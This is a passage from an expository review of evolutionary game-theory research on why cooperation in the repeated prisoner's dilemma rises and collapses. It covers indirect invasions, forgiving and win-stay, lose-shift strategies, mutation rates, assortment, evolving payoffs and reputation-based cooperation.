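García and van Veelen tested in simulations whether populations take these routes. Their agents were finite automata like Fogel's, but with no limit on the number of states. An automaton specifies a starting state, a move for each state, and the next state after each possible move by the partner. Unconditional defection needs only one state, and TFT needs two. Automata with enough states can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as desired, so the simulations did not exclude a winning strategy from the start.

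Each mutation added or deleted a state, changed the move in a state, or changed a transition between states, so a sequence of mutations could turn any automaton into any other. The plotted populations had 512 and 1,024 agents, with δ = 0.75 and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000 per agent. New mutants therefore appeared about once every 20 generations in the smaller population and once every 10 in the larger. The average payoff kept moving between high and low values in both populations, but it changed more smoothly in the larger one.

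To see whether the successful strategies were Nash equilibria, García and van Veelen had to compare each one with infinitely many rivals. They solved this by computing the best possible reply directly. For each state i of an automaton, let V(i) be the most that an opponent can expect to earn from that point on. Then

V(i) = max over the opponent's moves of [payoff now + δ × V(next state)].

The program starts with all values at zero and applies the equation repeatedly until they settle. It then plays the best reply against the automaton, plays the automaton against a copy of itself, and compares the payoffs of the best reply and the automaton.

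The best reply to TFT is worth 12 points when TFT is about to cooperate and 9 when it is about to defect. TFT begins a new game by cooperating, so the best reply earns (1 − δ) × 12 = 3, the same as TFT earns against itself, and TFT is an equilibrium. Unconditional cooperation has only one state, worth 16 points to an opponent that always defects. The best reply therefore earns 4, and unconditional cooperation is not an equilibrium.

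Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria, even though they repeatedly left these equilibria. The measured share of time is a lower bound because the test handles only single strategies, not mixtures.

García and van Veelen then classified how each equilibrium ended. They considered a population to be at a strategy when at least 90% of agents used it, which filtered out the constant arrival of short-lived mutants. They counted a departure as an indirect invasion if one or more neutral mutants entered, followed by a mutant with an advantage. If a mutant with a disadvantage entered instead, they put the departure in a separate category. They counted a chain of neutral mutants only once, so harmless drift from one equilibrium to the next did not inflate the total.

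Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of transitions in populations above 500 agents and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. The theory predicts this rise with population size, because large populations rarely move against selection but still drift. The percentages also depend somewhat on the 90% threshold. A much higher threshold would count every short-lived mutant as a transition, while a much lower one would hide mixtures of strategies.

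The theorem shows that there is a way out of defection as well as cooperation, but not how often a population will take either, so it is compatible with different levels of cooperation. Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) concluded that populations would on average be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative despite the instability. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) also used automata of unlimited size, but found defection substantially more frequent than cooperation when agents met at random.

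### Whether smarter strategies can escape

García and van Veelen conclude from these results that "the collapse of cooperation is unavoidable under evolutionary learning", however smart the strategies are. They write that the same should hold for any kind of machine, including Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

One response is to design a strategy that tests its partners. When two such testers meet, they defect in the first round, defect again in the second to show that they retaliate, and cooperate from the third round on. If a partner cooperates in the second round, the tester defects against it for the rest of the game. Unconditional cooperators are therefore no longer neutral in this population and cannot spread by drift.

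The test greatly reduces payoffs in short games, since two testers earn 2.125 at δ = 0.75 instead of 3. More importantly, it checks only one situation. A mutant that passes the test and then cooperates whatever happens earns the same 2.125, so it can spread by drift. Another mutant can then pass the test, defect from the third round on and earn about 2.69. Adding more tests at fixed times leaves the same weakness, because a mutant may have lost the ability to retaliate in any later cooperative round, and the tests would not reveal it. In Axelrod's study, the evolved agents that probed their partners with early defections also used the results to exploit them, and he doubted that these agents would do well in other environments.

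The argument requires the right mutants to exist. García and van Veelen extend their claim to all machines because every machine's strategy belongs to the complete set of strategies, but that is not sufficient. ALLD, ALLC and TFT also belong to the complete set, yet ALLD is stable when those three are the only strategies available. The conclusion still holds for Turing machines, since a program can always include an exception for one particular history. Agents with a fixed design may be unable to change their reaction to one situation without changing others, in which case the mutation may not be neutral.

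García and Traulsen argue that stabilising cooperation is relatively straightforward if the designer of an agent knows all possible invaders. But an artificial agent may meet others with a different internal architecture, and these can deviate in ways the designer did not account for.

Even when a way out exists, the theorem does not give the time that a population needs to find it. Suppose that each new agent mutates with probability u, that a fraction p of all mutations produces the required neutral mutant, and that this mutant has to reach a share x of the population. By the same reasoning as for the replacement of TFT, the average wait is roughly

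x/(up) generations.

With u at one in ten thousand and x = 5/9, as in the TFT example, the wait is about 5,600 generations if every mutation is suitable, 560,000 if one in a hundred is, and 5.6 million if one in a thousand is. The second mutant then has to arrive before the first drifts back to a lower share.

The wait for an indirect invasion therefore depends on how agents store their strategies. A single mutation can turn a two-state TFT automaton into an unconditional cooperator, either by making its defecting state cooperate or by stopping an opponent's defection from leading to that state. A strategy with separate instructions for retaliating in different rounds would lose its protection more gradually. If a mutation removed only the retaliation against a defection in round ten, the second mutant would defect in just that round, and its advantage would be only 0.019 points at δ = 0.75.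 Indirect invasions can therefore reduce cooperation slowly or end it abruptly.

Neutral mutants can also disappear when agents make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* showed that some pure strategies can be evolutionarily stable if players always have a chance of making a mistake, because mistakes expose differences between strategies that would otherwise stay hidden. *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, which also studied games with mistakes, reports that a very robust error-correcting strategy evolved in a finite-automaton model. These results do not contradict García and van Veelen's theorem, which assumes that agents carry out their strategies without error.

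Randomisation can have a similar effect. García and van Veelen's result extends to strategies that randomise after a limited number of histories, but not automatically to strategies that randomise in every round. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) evolved strategies that set a probability of cooperating after each kind of previous play. The evolutionary trajectories had a fixed point of either cooperation or defection, depending on the mutation rate, the rate at which new agents replaced old ones and the length of memory.

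Intelligence may help cooperation more than García and van Veelen's conclusion suggests. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) studied repeated public-goods games, in which several players decide whether to contribute to a common benefit. They found that longer memories make it easier for cooperation to evolve, especially in small groups, because they increase the number of ways to stabilise it. Even if no single strategy lasts forever, a population can benefit because it may move from one cooperative strategy to another or return to cooperation sooner.

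More memory is not always an advantage. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) compared players who could learn memory-one strategies with players who could respond only to the partner's last move and players who could not respond at all. In the infinitely repeated donation game, players with fewer strategies to choose from could dominate those with more.

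García and van Veelen argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how agents explore new strategies than on how cleverly they carry out the ones they have. The formula for the wait supports this. A longer memory can change the wait only through p and x, whereas if mutation produces non-retaliating agents a hundred times less often, the average wait becomes a hundred times longer.

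## What makes cooperative periods longer or shorter

A cooperative period ends when so few agents retaliate that defectors profit. This doesn't happen if retaliators earn more than agents that never retaliate, because selection then keeps retaliation common. If the two earn the same or nearly the same, the loss of retaliation can be delayed but not prevented. Mistakes, memory, mutation and the way agents meet all affect this difference in payoff.

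### Mistakes and forgiveness

Mistakes lower the payoffs of tit-for-tat (TFT) players because one accidental defection starts a feud of alternating defections. Generous tit-for-tat ends feuds by cooperating with some probability q after a partner's defection. In each round of a feud, one of the two players is responding to a defection, so the feud has probability q of ending. It therefore lasts 1/q rounds on average, or three rounds if q is one third.

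Too much forgiveness makes deliberate defection profitable. A player who defects once saves the cost c of cooperating, but loses the benefit b in the next round if there is one (probability δ) and the partner doesn't forgive (probability 1 − q). Defection is therefore unprofitable when c < δ(1 − q)b, which means q < 1 − c/(δb). With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, the limit on q is 5/9 at δ = 0.75 and 2/3 in an endless game. The same formula gives the largest safe share of unconditional cooperators (ALLC) in a TFT population, because a permanent defector does equally well whether every partner forgives half the time or half the partners always forgive.

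The next table shows both effects in an endless game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where every agent makes the wrong move 1% of the time. The payoffs come from a standard formula for how often two such strategies cooperate. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* uses the same formula.

| Residents' chance of forgiving a defection | Residents' payoff per round | Payoff of a lone ALLC mutant | Payoff of a lone ALLD mutant |
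|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.00 | 2.95 | 1.05 |
| 1/10 | 2.83 | 2.95 | 1.34 |
| 1/3 | 2.94 | 2.96 | 2.02 |
| 2/3 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 2.99 |

Generous tit-for-tat makes cooperative periods longer but does not stop them from ending. When residents forgive one defection in three, the advantage of a mutant that always cooperates (ALLC) falls from 0.95 points per round to about 0.02, so ALLC spreads little faster than it would by drift. The residents also still do much better than a permanent defector (ALLD). However, any mutant slightly more forgiving than the residents has a small advantage too, so selection slowly raises the probability of forgiving a defection (q) until it reaches about two thirds, where defectors can invade.

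In 1992, Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund found that generous tit-for-tat could succeed when they simulated populations with many random strategies that responded only to the partner's last move. Defectors did best at first. Strict reciprocators close to tit-for-tat then displaced them, and more generous players replaced the strict ones. According to an article in Discover, less forgiving players make the generous players' success possible and then disappear. Sigmund warned in the article against treating this tendency towards generosity as the usual outcome.

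In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) showed that a mixed population of memory-one strategies can oscillate persistently between more and less cooperation, sometimes periodically and sometimes chaotically. In the chaotic cases, tiny differences in the starting population lead to very different histories, so the length of one cooperative period is a poor guide to the length of the next.

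### Win-stay, lose-shift

Mistakes can also stop the drift towards ALLC. If nobody makes mistakes, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) players and ALLC players all cooperate in every round and earn the same, but mistakes let WSLS players exploit ALLC players. A WSLS player that defects by accident against ALLC gets T, which counts as a good payoff, so it keeps defecting until another mistake by either player makes it switch back. In a long game, it defects half the time. With the payoffs and error rate in the table above, a lone ALLC player among WSLS players earns about 1.5 points per round, while the WSLS players earn about 2.94 with one another, so selection removes the ALLC player.

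In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that this strategy, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful in simulations with mutation, selection and a wide variety of probabilistic strategies.

WSLS is more vulnerable to ALLD than TFT is. A permanent defector alternates between T and P against WSLS, so in a very long game WSLS resists it only if

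R > (T + P)/2.

In a donation game, the benefit-to-cost ratio must be above 2 for WSLS to be protected against defectors. If the game ends at random, with probability δ of another round, the ratio must be above 1 + 1/δ, which is 2.33 at δ = 0.75, whereas TFT needs only 1/δ, or 1.33. A WSLS population can also lose its protection later if the payoffs evolve and the ratio falls below this limit.

With the payoffs that Axelrod used, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so mistakes determine which strategy earns more. In an example from *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* with an error rate of 0.1%, WSLS players earn 2.995 with one another and a defector earns 2.999 against them. Defectors also earn more than WSLS players when the partner is a defector, so they earn more in every mixture of the two strategies.

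Even when WSLS can resist defectors, it has difficulty replacing them, because it cooperates with a permanent defector every second round. At δ = 0.75 and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, WSLS players do better than defectors only if they make up more than two thirds of the population, while the threshold for TFT players is one sixth. The LessWrong post *The Pavlov Strategy* also concludes that TFT can do better than WSLS, which it calls Pavlov, when defectors are a large majority.

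TFT and WSLS can therefore succeed one after the other. *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?* (Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg, 2007) analyses mutation and selection among ALLD, ALLC, TFT and WSLS in a finite population whose members make mistakes. Selection favours ALLD if the benefit of cooperation is below a critical value, and WSLS if it is above. Selection never favours TFT in the long run, but TFT's presence lowers the critical value, so it can make cooperation more common by helping WSLS get started.

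The success of WSLS also depends on both players moving at the same time. If they take turns, generous tit-for-tat wins simulations of strategies with short memories, according to *Human Cooperation in the Simultaneous and the Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studied the alternating game with mistakes, using every strategy that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out. The populations settled at a few equilibria. Two were uncooperative strict Nash equilibria, one consisting of ALLD and the other of Grim, which never cooperates again after a defection. In the cooperative equilibrium, several strategies coexisted. The most common was Forgiver, which punishes a defection once and then tries to cooperate again.

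### What a longer memory adds

WSLS depends on an agent's own last move as well as its partner's. Baek and colleagues measured how much this extra information matters by comparing memory-one strategies with reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move. In their populations, 100 agents played an infinitely repeated donation game with an error rate of 1%. Mutations were so rare that at most two strategies were present at once.

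With deterministic reactive strategies, the familiar cycle remained, and the fixation probability of tit-for-tat (TFT) among defectors was 0.013, barely above the neutral 0.01. The 16 deterministic memory-one strategies include win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), which changed the result. When the cost of cooperation was low, no single mutant had more than the neutral probability, 1/N, of taking over a WSLS population. The population spent 26.0% of its time at WSLS, more than at any other strategy, and 10.9% at always defect (ALLD). When the cost was above half the benefit, it spent 26.6% of its time at ALLD and 7.8% at WSLS. These figures are for moderately strong selection. With much stronger selection and low costs, the population spent nearly all its time at WSLS.

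Baek and colleagues then let agents cooperate with any probability between 0 and 1. This helped reactive strategies when the cost of cooperation was low, because it made generous tit-for-tat possible. Under weak selection, the most favoured reactive strategy was generous only if the cost was below about a quarter of the benefit. Among memory-one strategies, a variant of WSLS was the most favoured until the cost reached about 45% of the benefit. Letting agents remember their own last move roughly halved the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation, from about 4 to 2.2.

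However, the additional freedom made memory-one strategies less cooperative when costs were low. Many of the new mutants were close to WSLS and only slightly worse, so they sometimes took over. Some of them were easier for ALLD to invade. Populations also often used an imperfect version of WSLS, (1, 0, 0, x), which cooperates with probability x after both players defect.

A small x protects these players from ALLD. In a very long game, they cooperate with ALLD in a fraction x/(1 + x) of rounds, so ALLD cannot profit if x < b/c − 1. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, where WSLS would fail, any x below one half is enough. But a small x also slows recovery from mistakes, because two such players return to cooperation only when both try it in the same round. After an accidental defection, mutual defection lasts 1/x² rounds on average, which is 4 rounds if x is one half and 100 if x is one tenth.

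Mutants with a slightly higher x recover faster and therefore earn more in a cooperative population. Selection favours them until x is high enough for ALLD to invade. When the benefit-to-cost ratio is below 2, selection can therefore lead gradually to collapse, even though a memory of one round can stop the drift towards ALLC. Above 2, ALLD cannot invade at any value of x, and is most likely to spread through other mutants near WSLS.

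Longer memories could in theory allow cooperation at lower ratios. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* mentions a strategy that remembers five rounds and can sustain full cooperation at a ratio of only 1.2. It is unclear whether a population would evolve this strategy, because the number of possible strategies grows extremely fast with memory length. There are 16 deterministic strategies with a memory of one round, 65,536 with two and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with three, which is already too many for a systematic computer search.

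### How often agents mutate

Assuming that mutations are very rare makes models easier to calculate, but it also removes a protection against drift. If new agents mutate more often, a few defectors are nearly always present, so the ability to retaliate remains useful.

Josef Tkadlec, Christian Hilbe and Nowak tested this in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*. They used a population of 100 agents, each with one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. In each generation, every agent switched to a random strategy with probability u and otherwise updated by pairwise comparison. They averaged the results over at least a billion updates.

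When the mutation rate is 100% (u = 1), agents choose at random and cooperate half the time. As the rate falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, because defection does best in a population of random strategies. Cooperation jumps to nearly 100% when the mutation rate falls below about 10%, then declines towards zero again as the rate approaches around 0.01%. Cooperation is highest at mutation rates between 1% and 3%, or one to three random new strategies per generation. For memory-one strategies, the best rates are slightly higher, at 3% to 5%.

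A simpler version with ALLD, ALLC and generous tit-for-tat shows why. In one example, a cooperator gave up 70% of the benefit it provided, and generous players forgave one defection in ten. The population cooperated about 90% of the time at mutation rates between roughly 2.5% and 6%, but almost everyone defected at rates below 0.4%.

In this example, frequent mutation regularly introduces generous tit-for-tat players into a population of defectors, so the generous players more easily reach the number they need to gain an advantage. It also introduces defectors into a cooperative population, where they exploit ALLC players ten times as often as they exploit generous players. If 3% of the agents are defectors and the benefit is 1, generous players earn 0.019 points per round more than ALLC players. When the two types compare payoffs, an ALLC player copies a generous player about 55% of the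 time, and a generous player copies an ALLC player about 45% of the time, given the strength of selection in these simulations. This small difference applies to every such comparison, so ALLC can no longer take over by drift.

In the paper's test of ALLC's role, replacing ALLC with a second copy of ALLD kept cooperation high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, even though it made defecting mutants more common. With ALLC present, cooperation had collapsed at low mutation rates because these unconditional cooperators could spread.

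Intermediate mutation rates allowed high levels of cooperation even when the benefit-to-cost ratio was only slightly above 1. The variation did not have to be heritable, since random differences in behaviour between agents with the same strategy also helped. Frequent mutation protects cooperation by keeping the population mixed, not by making individual strategies safer, so the protection disappears if the mutation rate later falls.

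In simulations by Iliopoulos and colleagues, higher mutation rates turned cooperation into defection, which looks like the opposite result. They placed 1,024 agents on a 32-by-32 grid, and each agent played one round with each of its eight neighbours per update. Five genes set an agent's probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. All probabilities started at one half, and each mutation replaced one with a random number.

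When mutation was rare and agents were seldom replaced, populations evolved a strategy that cooperated 98.9% of the time after mutual cooperation and 23.4% of the time after only the partner had defected. Above a critical mutation rate, they evolved defection instead. When the researchers changed the mutation rate abruptly during a run, the population moved from defection to cooperation and back. They attribute this to uncertainty, because a conditional strategy is useful only if an agent's past moves help predict its next ones, and frequent mutation fills the neighbourhood with unfamiliar strategies.

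Faster replacement had the same effect because it shortens the games. Two neighbours play about 50 rounds together on average if each update replaces 1% of agents, and about five if it replaces 10%. Cooperation survived higher mutation rates when agents remembered two rounds instead of one.

These findings agree with those of Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak at high mutation rates, where cooperation also collapsed. They differ at low rates, perhaps because the grid protects cooperators or because the runs were too short. At 1% replacement, 500,000 updates are only about 5,000 generations, and retaliation can take longer than that to disappear by drift. Iliopoulos and colleagues did observe such drift in individual genes. In a cooperative population, the gene that set the response to mutual defection was hardly used and began to change at random. It returned to its useful value only after defectors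 had invaded.

In Nowak's 2026 simulations with 100 agents, cooperative periods became shorter on average as the mutation rate increased. A population with shorter cooperative periods can still cooperate more overall if it also leaves defection sooner. In large populations, Nowak found that more mutation favoured cooperation up to an error threshold, beyond which cooperation fell sharply.

### Which mutants are possible

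The kinds of mutants that appear matter as much as their number. Baek and colleagues usually drew each new probability uniformly between 0 and 1. When they made values close to 0 and 1 more likely, cooperation rose slightly at an error rate of 1% and much more at 0.01%, especially at intermediate costs.

The strategy (0, 1, 0, 0) did well only because its most dangerous rival, an exact copy of ALLD, almost never appeared. It cooperates only after it has cooperated and its partner has defected. Two such players usually defect against each other, but an accidental cooperation can start a long series of one-sided cooperation, which raises their average payoff. ALLD could easily invade, but a random mutant nearly always has at least a small chance of cooperating after every outcome, and against such mutants (0, 1, 0, 0) behaves almost like ALLD. Under weak selection, it was the most favoured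 strategy at intermediate costs.

Researchers choose which mutants can appear in a model, and this choice alone can produce cooperation. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen criticise the set of ALLD, ALLC and TFT because two of its three strategies are cooperative. Without selection, a population that jumps at random between these strategies would spend two thirds of its time cooperating. With all eight deterministic strategies of this kind, it would cooperate half the time.

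García and Traulsen compared different sets of strategies in simulations with selection and found that the three-strategy model modestly overestimates cooperation. One of the strategies it omits cooperates once and then always defects. This strategy can be about as common as ALLD, though most modellers would leave it out. With very strong selection, TFT and ALLD were again the most common strategies. García and Traulsen recommend checking the three-strategy model's results against a complete set of strategies rather than rejecting the model.

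### Meeting one's own type

In the cases described so far, agents mostly meet at random. If offspring stay close to their parents, or agents imitate their neighbours, they meet others with the same strategy more often than they would by chance. Biologists call this assortment. The simplest way to model it is to assume that an agent meets its own type with probability α and a random member of the population otherwise.

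Assortment helps TFT most when TFT is rare. At δ = 0.75, with the usual payoffs, a rare TFT player among defectors earns 3α + 0.75(1 − α), and a defector earns 1. TFT earns more if α is above one ninth, so it can spread without first becoming more common by chance. The next table shows how assortment changes the share that TFT needs to outperform ALLD and the share of unconditional cooperators that a TFT population can safely contain.

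| Chance of meeting one's own type (α) | Share TFT needs against ALLD | Safe share of ALLC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 65% |
| 0.2 | none | 78% |
| 0.3 | none | 94% |

A small amount of assortment nearly removes the obstacle to leaving defection but does much less to prevent a return to it. At α = 0.1, unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can still become common enough through drift for defectors to gain an advantage. With these three strategies, assortment prevents a return to defection only when α reaches c/b, which is one third here. At that point even ALLC can resist defectors, and cooperation no longer depends on repetition.

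*Direct reciprocity in structured populations* reports simulations in which defection prevailed when agents met at random. With a small amount of assortment added to repeated games, selection produced high levels of cooperation, mostly through conditional strategies. Iliopoulos and colleagues likewise found that cooperation evolved over a wider range of mutation and replacement rates when offspring stayed near their parents than when they could appear anywhere on the grid.

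Agents can also create assortment if they are free to leave a partner. Cooperators then stay together, while defectors repeatedly have to find new partners and often meet other defectors. In *Repeated games with partner choice*, Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) found substantially more cooperation in simulations with this option than without it. They attribute part of the increase to assortment, which here requires neither relatives nor fixed neighbourhoods.

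## Collapse caused by changing payoffs and reputations

In the models covered so far, payoffs stay fixed while strategies evolve, and agents respond only to their own partners' moves. Cooperation can also collapse because the payoffs change, or because agents change how they use other agents' opinions. Unlike the loss of unused retaliation, these changes can spread because they raise an agent's payoff while cooperation lasts.

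### When payoffs evolve along with strategies

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let mutations change an agent's payoffs as well as its strategy. Their agents have memory-one strategies and play an infinitely repeated donation game. Each agent has its own benefit B, which it receives when its partner cooperates, and its own cost C, which it pays when it cooperates. A mutation that raises one also raises the other, according to the rule

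B = γC + k.

Here γ is the extra benefit for each extra point of cost, and k is a constant. Neither symbol has its earlier meaning. Populations have 100 agents and start at B = 3 and C = 1, so k is 1.75 when γ is 1.25.

At first only strategies evolved, and cooperation became common. Stewart and Plotkin then added payoff mutations, each of which changed B by up to 0.1 in either direction. In a cooperative population, everyone receives B and loses C in every round, so an agent gains from any mutation that widens the gap between B and C. Raising B by 0.1 raises C by only 0.08, which gives the mutant an extra 0.02 points per round. This advantage is enough for the mutant to take over the population about 86% of the time, because selection in this model acts on each agent's total payoff against all 99 others.

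The reward for mutual cooperation therefore rises, but the benefit-to-cost ratio falls. By the time the cost C has risen from 1 to 5, the benefit B has risen from 3 to 8. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 3 points instead of 2, while defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 8 instead of 3. The temptation payoff rises from 1.5 to almost 2.7 times the reward.

To find out which strategies can withstand this, Stewart and Plotkin looked for evolutionary robust ones, which under strong selection means Nash equilibria. They proved that, apart from a class that drift quickly removes, a robust memory-one strategy must always cooperate with its own kind, always defect against it, or take turns with it. Let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the probabilities that a player cooperates after only its partner defected, after only the player itself defected, and after both defected. A strategy that always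 cooperates after mutual cooperation is robust if

p₃ < (B/C)(1 − p₂) and p₄ < (B/C − 1)(1 − p₂).

The factor 1 − p₂ is the chance that the player punishes a defection in the next round. Both conditions become harder to meet as the ratio falls. Win-stay, lose-shift loses its protection once C passes about 2.3, where the ratio drops below 2. The share of defections that generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive falls from two thirds at the start to three eighths when C is 5. Strict tit-for-tat meets both conditions as long as B exceeds C.

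Robust cooperative strategies therefore never disappear completely, but they become rarer. The next table applies the conditions to all memory-one strategies that maintain mutual cooperation, and the corresponding conditions to all that maintain mutual defection.

| Cost C | Benefit B | Reward B − C | Ratio B/C | Robust share of cooperative strategies | Robust share of defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
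| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 2 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 14.25 | 4.25 | 1.43 | 18% | 32% |

When fewer cooperative strategies are robust, a population more often drifts to a strategy that defectors can invade. In the simulations, defection came to dominate even though the reward for mutual cooperation kept rising. The average payoff often fell too. At C = 5, a population earns less than it did at the start if its rate of cooperation has fallen by more than a third.

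The collapse also occurred under weak selection, with small changes to strategies instead of random ones, and when payoff mutations were a thousand times rarer than strategy mutations. It persisted to varying degrees for γ up to 2.

### When evolving payoffs do not destroy cooperation

Higher costs spread among cooperators only if γ is above 1, and they lower the benefit-to-cost ratio only if γ is below the current ratio. Payoff evolution therefore does this damage only when γ is between 1 and that ratio, which is 3 when B = 3 and C = 1. If the benefit can rise while the cost stays the same, the ratio improves. Cooperation survived in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations of this case.

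When γ is below 1, cooperators gain from lower costs instead. At γ = 0.75, populations that started with B = 6 and C = 5 mostly defected at first. The cost then fell towards zero, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The falling cost raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 1 towards 2.25, and cooperators took over.

The result also depends on who receives the larger benefit. In the main model, a mutation changes how much an agent gains from its partner's help. Stewart and Plotkin give the example of marine bacteria that release iron-binding molecules for common use. A cell with a better uptake system gets more from this shared supply but spends more energy on uptake. If a mutation instead makes an agent's help more valuable to its partner and more costly to itself, selection works against it. In simulations of this case, costs and benefits fell, and cooperation increased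 even though its payoff was slightly lower. An agent that evolves only to give more generous help would therefore not set off this kind of collapse.

In another version, Stewart and Plotkin let cooperators evolve a way to recover a fraction α of the benefit when their partner defected, which makes the sucker's payoff αB − C. Once α is above C/B, cooperating is the better reply to a defector, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a snowdrift game. Cooperation collapsed as before, but α then rose to its maximum of 1 and strategies that take turns cooperating became dominant. With B = 8, C = 5 and α = 1, taking turns yields an average of 5.5 points per round and mutual cooperation only 3, so less cooperation can mean higher payoffs in this game.

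Payoff evolution can remove the conflict between individual and common interests. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* (Király, Varga and Garay, 2026) gives an example in which two predators hunt the same herd. Each predator either stalks its prey or chases it. Chasing takes more effort but helps the other hunter. Medium-sized predators face a prisoner's dilemma and stalk, but larger ones catch more food, so selection increases body size. Eventually, one catch can feed two predators. Chasing is then less risky, because a hunter that catches nothing can eat what its partner leaves, and all the predators chase.

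Király and colleagues call this a toy model, and its outcome depends on the chosen values. Here, a lone stalker among the largest predators gets exactly the same payoff as the chasers. If the payoff penalty for stalking were slightly smaller, stalkers could invade again.

Payoffs can also change without mutations, for example when agents use up a shared resource. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020) analysed games in which agents choose between low and high resource use, and each choice's payoff depends on the state of the resource. An agent may gain by being the first to exploit a plentiful resource heavily, or the first to hold back when the resource is depleted. Persistent cycles occurred in only some of these games, and only if the resource changed slowly enough compared with the agents' strategies. In *Endogenous Feedback in Coevolutionary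 Games Reshapes the Stability of Cooperation* (2025), where payoffs depend directly on the current level of cooperation, populations end in full defection, full cooperation or a stable mixture.

### Reputation and the enemy of an enemy

Reputation lets agents cooperate with partners they rarely meet, because they can learn from others how those partners behave. *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) simulates 100 agents that meet at random and keep a private score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. An agent raises its partner's score by 0.3 when both cooperate and usually lowers it by the same amount when the partner defects.

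Before choosing a move, an agent also consults others. It multiplies its own score for each adviser by that adviser's score for the partner and adds up the products. If the sum is Σ, it cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−Σ/0.2]).

Gross and De Dreu compared two ways of choosing advisers. Friend-focused agents ignore everyone they dislike. Heider agents, which follow rules described by the psychologist Fritz Heider, also consult their enemies and conclude the opposite of what they hear. Suppose an agent's only adviser is an enemy it scores at −0.5, and that enemy scores the partner at −0.5. The product is +0.25, so a Heider agent cooperates with probability 78%. A friend-focused agent ignores the enemy, which leaves a sum of zero and a 50% chance of cooperation.

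These agents then competed with unconditional defectors. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 4, and after every ten interactions one agent updated its strategy, usually by copying a successful one. Friend-focused agents could hold out against defectors, but they formed small communities that did not cooperate with one another, so overall cooperation stayed low. A few Heider agents connected these communities, because two strangers would cooperate if they had a common enemy. Heider agents at first gained more cooperating partners and higher payoffs, so they spread, and cooperation increased.

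Defectors entered once Heider agents had largely replaced friend-focused ones. In simulations without selection, populations made up only of Heider agents split into two hostile camps 93% of the time and otherwise formed one large group. When everyone in a divided population dislikes the same defector, a friend-focused agent considers only its friends' opinions, which count against cooperating. A Heider agent also treats its enemies' bad opinions as a reason to cooperate. If the camps are similar in size, its friends' and enemies' opinions largely cancel out. Heider agents in a clearly smaller camp may even lean towards cooperating, since most of the bad opinions come from their enemies.

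Tests with two types at a time support this explanation. Without friend-focused agents, Heider agents could not survive against defectors, whereas friend-focused agents could survive without Heider agents, though with little cooperation. High cooperation required both types, but selection did not keep them in a safe proportion. Heider agents lost their advantage as they became common, so without defectors the population could drift back to friend-focused agents. With defectors present, cooperation often collapsed before this could happen. The camps then dissolved, friend-focused agents built new small communities among the defectors, and the cycle began again.

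More memory made the cycle faster. Gross and De Dreu counted 6 cycles per 1,000 generations when each agent could remember its relationships with only 33 others, 19 when it could remember 66, and 24 when it could remember all of them. Overall cooperation still rose with memory. As in the basic cycle, the order may depend on including only three types.

An earlier model produced similar swings with simpler rules. *Cooperation under Indirect Reciprocity and Imitative Trust* (Saavedra, Smith and Reed-Tsochas, 2010) gave each agent two scores that others could see. Its reputation score rises when it helps someone and falls when it refuses. Its trust score rises when it receives help and falls when someone refuses to help it. A potential donor checks one score and helps if that score is above a threshold. A donor that relies on trust is therefore imitating earlier donors. The 144 possible pairs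 of thresholds include unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection.

When Saavedra and colleagues fixed how often donors relied on trust, cooperation prevailed only if donors used it less than 80% of the time. Trust is an unreliable guide because a defector's trust score rises whenever anyone helps it. The researchers then started with unconditional defectors and let mutation and selection act on both the thresholds and the use of imitation. The average payoff kept fluctuating between 0 and its maximum of 45, and no strategy remained dominant.

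Saavedra and colleagues did not trace which mutants ended the cooperative periods, so the cause may have been drift rather than imitation. If everyone helps, everyone has a high score, and a donor that would refuse agents with low scores earns the same as one that helps anybody. The population could then lose its selective donors by chance, as it loses tit-for-tat players in the basic cycle. In Gross and De Dreu's model, by contrast, selection initially favours the agents that later let defectors in.

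### How successful cooperation changes its own conditions

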